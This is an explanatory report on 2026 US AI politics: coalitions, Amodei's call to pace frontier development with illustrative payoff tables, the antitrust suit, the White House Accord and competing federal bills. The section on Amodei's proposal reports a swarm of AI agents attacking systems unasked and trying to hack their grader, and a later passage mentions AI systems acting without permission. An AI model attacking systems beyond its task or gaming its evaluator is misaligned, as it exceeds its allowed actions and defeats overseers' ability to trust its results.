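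The charge is weaker against the declaration itself. The institute published it, invited the guests, paid for advertising and organized the assembly, all under its own name. Many of its partners also held their views before they met Tegmark. Weingarten said the teachers' union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it", and Allen had covered AI for Bannon's show. A useful test would be whether these partners keep campaigning on AI if the institute's money stops.

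Dependence on one sponsor can cause trouble even when the money is public. The institute chose the guests, wrote the preamble, commissioned the poll and hosted the assembly. Unions and churches can leave, but they would have to find another organization to do that work. The alliance of unions and environmentalists in Wisconsin collapsed partly because the unions that supplied its staff weakened. Allen also has doubts about sponsored movements, and told the New Orleans meeting that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement", though people could inspire one.

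### The charge of making Bannon respectable

Critics on the left object that progressives who appear with Bannon lend him respectability. The writer Nathalie Maréchal titled an article "Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy. Pick a Side". In May 2026 Maréchal joined the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna on their podcast to criticize Sanders for hosting a panel on existential risk with Tegmark. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) call the panel the latest stop on Sanders's "descent into doomerism". In their view, he had also accepted a false account of the danger.

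The objection to Bannon is partly about his plans for AI. People who think Trump is undermining democracy have reason to fear a president with more power over the technology, especially if they worry about surveillance. If Bannon got his way, a winner-takes-all outcome might favor the government instead of a company. Progressives who helped him weaken the companies could end up strengthening a leader they fear more.

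Sanders answered that regulating AI is neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". His supporters can add that he gave up very little. He called the president ignorant minutes before Bannon spoke, kept his position on China, and sponsored nothing with Bannon. Javorsky kept hearing another argument in New Orleans, that people won't have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they get AI right. This is persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is near and dangerous, but it won't persuade Bender, who thinks the threat is hype, or anyone who considers the loss of democracy just as urgent.

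The feminists and conservatives who opposed pornography in the 1980s mostly dealt with a similar problem by keeping apart. Sanders and Bannon have cooperated much more openly, but only through signatures, speeches and compliments, which require less of them than running a joint campaign or sharing credit for a law.

Progressives may also lack a story of their own about AI. If so, they are likely to borrow one from their partners, either the safety faction's story about losing control of machines or Bannon's about defeating oligarchs and China. Ekō's petition suggests they have the beginnings of one, in which billionaires use everyone else as test subjects, but it doesn't explain what AI should be for, beyond general hopes for dignity and shared prosperity. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* warned in the spring that Sanders would find it hard to build a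 broad coalition of AI skeptics, even though many Americans share his doubts.

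## Rival AI companies and the call to slow down together, 2026

On September 12, 2026, three days before Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon shared a stage in Washington, the head of Anthropic asked his own industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies were improving their models faster than they could learn to control them. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed that same day. Altman and Musk had been on opposite sides of a federal trial four months earlier.

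### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for the appeal. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. They also tried to hack the grader evaluating their work. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

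He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

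His plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outsiders, such as the testing organization METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress".
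- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals and asked governments to require the same of other companies, but it did not commit to slowing down alone. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so his proposal is much milder than the six-month halt in the 2023 letter or the ban Sanders wanted.

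### Support in principle, and commitments

Employees of the rival companies had raised the same problem in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Another signer, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

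The July signers asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown. The heads of the companies went further in September, but only Amodei made a specific commitment.

| Who | What they supported in September | What they committed their company to |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Slower improvement of models, coordinated across the industry | Embedded evaluators, but no speed limit |
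| Altman, OpenAI | Amodei's call, and a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements" | Starting safety work without waiting for a law, but no speed limit |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | Amodei's call | Nothing specific reported |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Amodei's call | Nothing specific reported |

All of this is weaker than OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a rival that came close to building AGI first. The word "pacing" may also be holding a conflationary alliance together. One executive could use it to mean a limit on how fast models improve, another to mean more testing before each release, and a third to mean federal rules that also bind competitors. None of the four men had to sign a common text, so they did not have to find out whether they meant the same thing.

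### Why each company might race anyway

A small example shows why companies might sincerely want a joint slowdown and still not slow down. Suppose two companies each choose to slow or to race. If both slow, each gets 4, because they still share a large market and are less likely to cause a disaster. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. (The numbers are invented.)

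If the rival slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least two thirds. Both companies like the joint slowdown best, but each will race if it thinks the other is only 60 percent likely to slow.

A company that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, since cheating would get it 3 instead of 4. Public statements like those of September 12 could therefore help without binding anyone, as long as they raise each company's confidence in the others.

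But suppose racing alone could lead to a winner-takes-all outcome, so the payoff for it rises from 3 to 5. A company that races now gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival slows, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races, so racing is better whatever the rival does. The pact therefore fails even if both companies fully understand the danger. Both race and get 2, although both could have had 4 by slowing down. Trust no longer helps, because even a company that is certain its rival will slow does better by racing.

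| One company's choice | If the rival slows | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race for an ordinary prize | 3 | 2 |
| Race for a winner-takes-all prize | 5 | 2 |
| Race for a winner-takes-all prize, with a certain penalty of 2 | 3 | 0 |

A penalty can restore the pact. When every company that races is sure to lose 2, a company does better by slowing if its rival slows, and no worse if its rival races. If regulators catch only half of the companies that race, the penalty must be 4 to have the same average effect.

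Verification can also help without a penalty, as long as it works quickly. Suppose evaluators have an even chance of catching a company that races alone, early enough for its rival to start racing too, in which case each gets 2. The cheater then averages 3.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 4 it would get by slowing too. The company it cheated averages 1 instead of 0. Slowing is again the better choice if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow. Discovering the cheating after the winner has taken lasting control would make no difference.

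Embedded evaluators therefore have practical value, though the real situation is harder than the example. With four companies, one that keeps racing may be enough to spoil the slowdown. If a company's three rivals decide independently, each must be about 87 percent likely to slow down for the chance that all three do to reach two thirds. Chinese developers are outside the group. Progress is also hard to measure from outside the companies. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss much of that growth, which is a reason to put them inside the companies.

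### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a joint slowdown raises a legal problem that separate slowdowns don't. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers will get less for their money. As evidence, they cite the exchange of September 12 and the employees' statement in July.

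The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of an agreement among rivals. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could "kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. So some of the people trying to stop the slowdown say they fear the same thing as the people proposing it.

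They will have to show that an essay and some approving replies amounted to an agreement, which may be difficult when three of the four executives promised so little. But anyone who wants a real slowdown faces a dilemma, because the pact that is safest in court is one too vague to work. Specific promises, shared limits and penalties for cheating would make the companies more likely to trust each other, but they would also be much better evidence of an illegal agreement.

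Amodei had expected this trouble and wrote that the government could mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting. Both may be right about different activities. A company can test its own models more carefully without anyone's permission, but it would take a serious legal risk by agreeing with a rival such as Google on how fast both may improve their models.

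The waiver has opponents in both parties. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who had also opposed the federal ban on state AI laws, said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. On the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), but also proposed a way to structure safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

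Regulators would use guidance to tell companies which conversations they consider lawful. Guidance is easier to issue than an exemption and easier to withdraw if companies abuse it, but it doesn't bind judges or prevent customers from suing. It could make companies comfortable sharing information about dangerous behavior in their models, while leaving an agreement to slow down about as risky as before.

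There was no public sign of a ruling or a settlement in the case by early December 2026.

### The White House Accord

President Trump had dismissed the call for regulation, and asked why the companies' leaders would want rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". On September 29 he offered them something milder. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the Accord covers much more than the superintelligence that Sanders wants to ban.)

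The signers accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei called it only "a start", but David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

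The White House added deadlines in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

Kanchwala pointed out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. A company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor risks embarrassment and the president's anger, but no fine. The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but does not commit to any. The Accord might supply some verification, but even that would do little for a slowdown if auditors reported only to the board of the company that hired them, because the company's rivals would learn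 nothing.

The Accord is also about controls, and Basu summed up its message on speed as "press ahead". It gave the companies a way to cooperate on safety with the president's approval, but only by leaving out the most difficult part of Amodei's proposal. The administration could reply that six competitors had accepted outside audits within three weeks, and that a binding law would have taken much longer. Amodei had made a similar complaint about slow institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

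### What the companies did that autumn

The companies kept launching products. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Nine days later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Musk conceded in November that his upcoming model was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that the one after it would overtake Opus within two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

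This doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise. Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast", and companies may have trained some of the autumn's models before September. Releases are also a poor measure of how fast a company is developing AI, because it can hold back its best model and still use it to build the next one. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Nobody had set a baseline in September, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies developed AI more slowly than they otherwise would have. Still, apart from Anthropic giving evaluators access, it is hard to find anything in their public conduct that a company determined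 to race would have done differently.

Anthropic also split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts bill on independent evaluation, a subject close to the first step of Amodei's plan. A law requiring every company to be evaluated would reduce their need to trust one another, and they could obey it without an antitrust waiver, so the split is more revealing than the releases. It doesn't show that either side was insincere, because a company can favor evaluation and dislike a particular bill. Altman had asked for a federal framework, which a Massachusetts law would not provide, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft federal bill.

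By late November the quarrels were more personal. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quoted an Axios report that top AI executives were pushing back against the view, which they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he believed people should surrender their free will to AI, and said legitimate democratic processes must govern the technology.

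### Whether the companies meant it

Critics of the companies noticed that the call to slow down came from the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader more than the companies behind it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". By the same reasoning, a company that is behind might welcome a slowdown for its rivals so that it could catch up.

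In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei was very concerned about the danger but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised about $81 billion, the largest IPO on record, according to the Associated Press. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

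Critics suspected Altman of seeking publicity when he signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the call for a slowdown invites the same suspicion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies don't usually sell shares with such warnings, but they also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence for or against that suspicion.

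Amodei had answered such charges in advance, writing that Anthropic had warned about these risks and argued for regulation since its founding, "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". He also argued that refusing to build AI would hand it to authoritarian powers, while a careful company that succeeds commercially can push its rivals to be careful too. Anthropic also takes some risk by admitting evaluators, who can report embarrassing incidents. Trump's question about bankruptcy also weakens the critics' case, because companies that cared only about profit would be taking a large risk by inviting strict rules.

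But the case for outside rules doesn't depend on the executives' motives. Two sincere companies still race in the example with a winner-takes-all prize. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf answered that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejected both Trump's view that AI needs no regulation and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei had asked governments to require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, so he and these critics agree that voluntary promises are not enough, but they disagree about how much influence the companies should have over the rules.

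## Drafting a federal AI safety law, 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI safety advocates, several AI companies and members of both parties wanted binding federal rules for the most powerful models. When they had to write the text, they found out how much they still disagreed about.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

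In June, Obernolte and Trahan had released a much larger draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors then turned part of the draft into a separate bill, Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

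The July bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to publish a report on each new model's risks and tell the government about any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control, within 72 hours. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that they were following it.

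The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether the plan was good enough. This evaluator would report at least every six months and have access to the company's records, staff and systems. It would need a federal license, which would require showing that it was independent of the AI industry. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would revoke an evaluator's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Losing the license would be the main penalty an evaluator faced, because victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for willful misconduct.

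The evaluators would apply a broad standard, under which a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and someone who expects it to escape human control can both accept that wording, much as Sunstein's legislators can agree on a "margin of safety". A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write more detailed rules.

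If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could order its developer to stop developing, releasing or using it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

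The bill would let officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation, but not lower it. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to build an equally capable model. Dangerous models could therefore fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

### Who gains and who loses from preemption

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by AI developers. The sponsors aimed this clause at frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, apply their general laws to AI, and regulate how people and businesses use it. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

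Many of the groups that defeated the 2025 ban on state AI laws would therefore have much less to lose. The child-safety campaigners would keep the laws they had fought for. AI safety advocates would lose the most, since they had worked for the state frontier laws, but they also most wanted a federal standard. The sponsors were offering them that standard in exchange for the state laws. But the terms were not better than June's in every respect, since the sponsors' summary doesn't mention the three-year limit on preemption.

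In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophe and give developers clear rules. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, liked that it applied only to a handful of companies. Fathom, a nonprofit that has long promoted independent verification, welcomed the bill and offered to help refine it.

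The House made little progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. LegiScan recorded no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced.

### The Senate talks

The Senate seemed closer to a deal in early September. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

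The negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to place AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Overriding those laws was probably one of the Republicans' conditions for supporting the bill, but they could not pass it alone. LawAI, a legal think tank, had calculated before the midterm elections that they would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster.

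Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had already raised concerns publicly on September 9. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the dispute as one over how far the bill should go. Cantwell had helped block preemption in 2025 but was now objecting to a bill that another Democrat was negotiating.

Senator Maria Cantwell made her fullest statement on October 7, when she outlined six principles for a law on frontier AI. They included mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, according to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that she wanted the federal government to take part in testing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive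 Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says the principles address "catastrophic risks and other AI harms".

Comparing these principles with the reported draft suggests where the two sides disagreed, although the negotiators may have seen it differently:

| Question | Reported Senate draft | Cantwell's principles |
|---|---|---|
| What must companies do? | Take reasonable care | Meet mandatory standards |
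| How would the government find dangerous models? | It could block unsafe ones; testing rules not reported | Continuous independent testing, with a federal role |
| Which harms matter? | Unsafe models | Catastrophes and other harms |

The first row may matter most. Under a duty of care, a court usually decides whether a company was reasonably careful only after something has gone wrong, while a mandatory standard sets out beforehand what the company must do. Companies may prefer the flexibility of a duty of care, but someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe has reason to want the standard.

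The committee's bill also had competition from an AI bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on it (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

By September 29 the committee's talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill before the lame duck, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. On the same day the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord, which gave senators who disliked binding rules a voluntary alternative to point to. By early December there was no public sign that the talks had produced a bill.

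### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had seemed to favor strong rules. It had supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, and in June Dario Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation". He wanted the government to regulate AI models as it regulates airplanes, with required technical tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he thought President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory.

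On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to lawmakers. The draft had the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act but made it much harder to stop a dangerous model. The comparison below draws on the bill's text and summary, and on two accounts of the draft, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

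| Provision | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Who blocks it | The secretary of commerce, by order | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| The court's role | Reviews the order afterward | Decides first, "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators |
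| Evaluators | Need a license and proof of independence | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Evaluators' deadline to report an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Updating the rules | Commerce sets minimum requirements | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
| State laws | Overrides frontier safety rules; spares child protection and general laws | Similar, but also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

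A judge deciding whether to block a model would also have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

Self-certification would matter because companies would choose their own evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Companies would also choose their evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, but a lenient evaluator could lose its license.

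The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in a few places. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research.

### The backlash and Anthropic's reply

The leak angered people who had counted Anthropic as an ally. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder to get a court to restrict a frontier model than under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can "evolve in time". Under the draft, stronger rules would have needed a new act of Congress, although Anthropic itself expects AI to advance very quickly. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company was on the defensive.

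Hashim also objected to the timing. Obernolte and Trahan had written their bill when AI safety mattered less in politics. After a summer of incidents in which AI systems had acted without permission, advocates expected Anthropic to ask for more than the FRONTIER Act, but it had asked for less.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on X that lawmakers had asked what the company's June proposals would look like as a bill, so it had shared a draft with a few congressional offices. He said the draft left out newer ideas, such as slowing frontier AI development, because Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply at length.

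Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He said that Anthropic had long opposed overriding state safety laws without a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the clause to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said the clause was there because some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation by the states or the federal government.

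He said Anthropic wanted courts to be able to block models quickly in an emergency, as they can act on urgent dangers in workplaces, but also wanted to guard "against abuse". He agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He also said that the harm threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

Mowshowitz thought this missed the main problem. Workplace dangers are ordinary risks that a judge can weigh against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He argued that the government should therefore be able to stop a model before arguing its case in court. He added that the government had already done this informally with Anthropic's Fable 5, damaging relations with American allies, so a formal procedure would be an improvement.

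Amodei later accepted responsibility for the draft and said he had not read it. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he published five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, slower progress at the frontier, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without needing people. The last two go well beyond the leaked draft. He also wrote that Anthropic had "made many mistakes", though he thought its record supported its strategy.

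The principles did not reunite everyone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called them a step in the right direction but thought making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei still rejected the pause that Lifland and colleagues had called for. In the National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

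### Self-interest, or a disagreement about government

One explanation for the rupture is that Anthropic put its business ahead of the aims it shared with safety advocates. It was about to sell shares to the public, and a sudden order to withdraw a model could have cost it a great deal. Lenient evaluators would also have been cheaper and less embarrassing for the company than strict ones.

Another explanation is that the allies had never agreed how far to trust the government with the power to stop a model. Hashim wrote that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic and that the company was now protecting itself. Amodei had said in June that the government should block dangerous AI. Advocates and Anthropic could both support that statement without noticing that they disagreed about whether an official may act before a judge approves.

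Some invented numbers show why that question divides people who all fear a catastrophe. Suppose wrongly suspending a safe model costs $2 billion, and leaving a dangerous one in use costs $98 billion. If the chance that a model is dangerous is *p*, suspending it costs 2(1 − *p*) billion dollars on average and leaving it in use costs 98*p* billion. Suspending is better whenever *p* is above 2 percent, but a judge who wanted proof that the danger was more likely than not would refuse to suspend the model until *p* passed 50 percent. If the harm were only $1 billion, close to the threshold in both texts, suspending would be better only when *p* was above two thirds.

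Officials might sometimes suspend a safe model to punish a company. At a *p* of 10 percent, a proper suspension in the $98 billion case saves $8 billion on average, and each abusive suspension wastes $2 billion. The power is worth having if officials abuse it fewer than four times for every proper use. People who expect a larger catastrophe would tolerate more abuse than people who expect a smaller one or a vindictive government.

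Distrust of government therefore explains why Anthropic wanted a judge involved early, though not why the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use.

Distrust of the federal executive also explains the rules for evaluators poorly. A company might fear that hostile officials would license only evaluators they could control, but a professional body could have set standards instead, and the draft required none. The limits on states are even harder to explain this way, because such a company has reason to want states as a check on the federal executive. Self-interest explains both provisions better. Cimino's account of the limits on states, that Anthropic offered them to win votes in Congress, is also plausible.

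But a company interested only in profit would probably not have asked for stricter rules on security and automated research, which would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. Amodei also admitted he had not read the text, which makes the text weaker evidence of what he wanted, but not of what the company was asking lawmakers to pass.

Both explanations seem partly right, and the revision Cimino promised could help show how much each one explains. If Anthropic accepts licensed evaluators and lets the states keep their powers but still insists that a judge decide first, the remaining disagreement is mostly about trust in government.

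## The alliance for faster AI development, and where it splits

The people who resist new rules on AI are also a coalition of people who disagree with each other. They include venture investors, most large AI companies, White House officials, advocates of open models, libertarians, construction unions, and people who want the United States to beat China. Some belong only part of the time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a leading donor to a super PAC that favors light regulation, but OpenAI's chief executive endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

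### Why each group wants speed

Investors and founders worry about the harm that delay causes. Suppose AI would lead to a treatment for a disease that kills a million people a year. A law that delayed the treatment by a year would lead to a million deaths, but nobody could say which patients the treatment would have saved. People harmed by a badly tested product can be identified and can hire lawyers, so legislators will hear much more about the dangers of speed than about the dangers of caution, even when caution does more harm.

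People who want to beat China fear that American restraint would achieve nothing, because China would carry on and then set the terms for everyone else. In an essay against safety regulation, Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which quotes the essay, argues that the industry has exaggerated this race. China's main national AI plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Talk of a race also helps companies lobby the government. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan, including in support of looser copyright rules. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of AI safety.) But China could gain a military advantage from AI without aiming for AGI, and several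 Chinese executives say they are aiming for it.

White House officials define winning differently. David Sacks says it means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so the government should help companies build quickly and sell widely. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction". That view is harder to defend after the progress of 2026, and it contradicts what OpenAI tells its investors and staff. Krishnan and OpenAI can still both oppose a patchwork of state laws, since he thinks the danger is remote and the company expects the benefits of AGI soon.

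Advocates of open models want anyone to be able to download, study and change an AI system, so that no company can cut off their access. Libertarians distrust regulators more than they distrust the companies, and some of them have found allies on the left. Gage notes that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that favors small government, both signed a letter against mandatory age checks.

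Construction unions support data centers because building them gives their members work now. A moratorium would take those wages away for the sake of benefits that might go to someone else. The unions have no obvious reason to care about preemption or open models, so they are allies on little besides data centers.

### Regulation as a route to a single winner

The coalition's best argument to people who fear concentrated power is that a law meant to restrain the leading companies can remove their competitors instead. Suppose audits, lawyers and safety staff cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million. The start-up sells itself to the larger company, and investors stop funding others like it. The regulator then has only a few companies to supervise, hires their former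 employees, and treats their habits as the industry standard.

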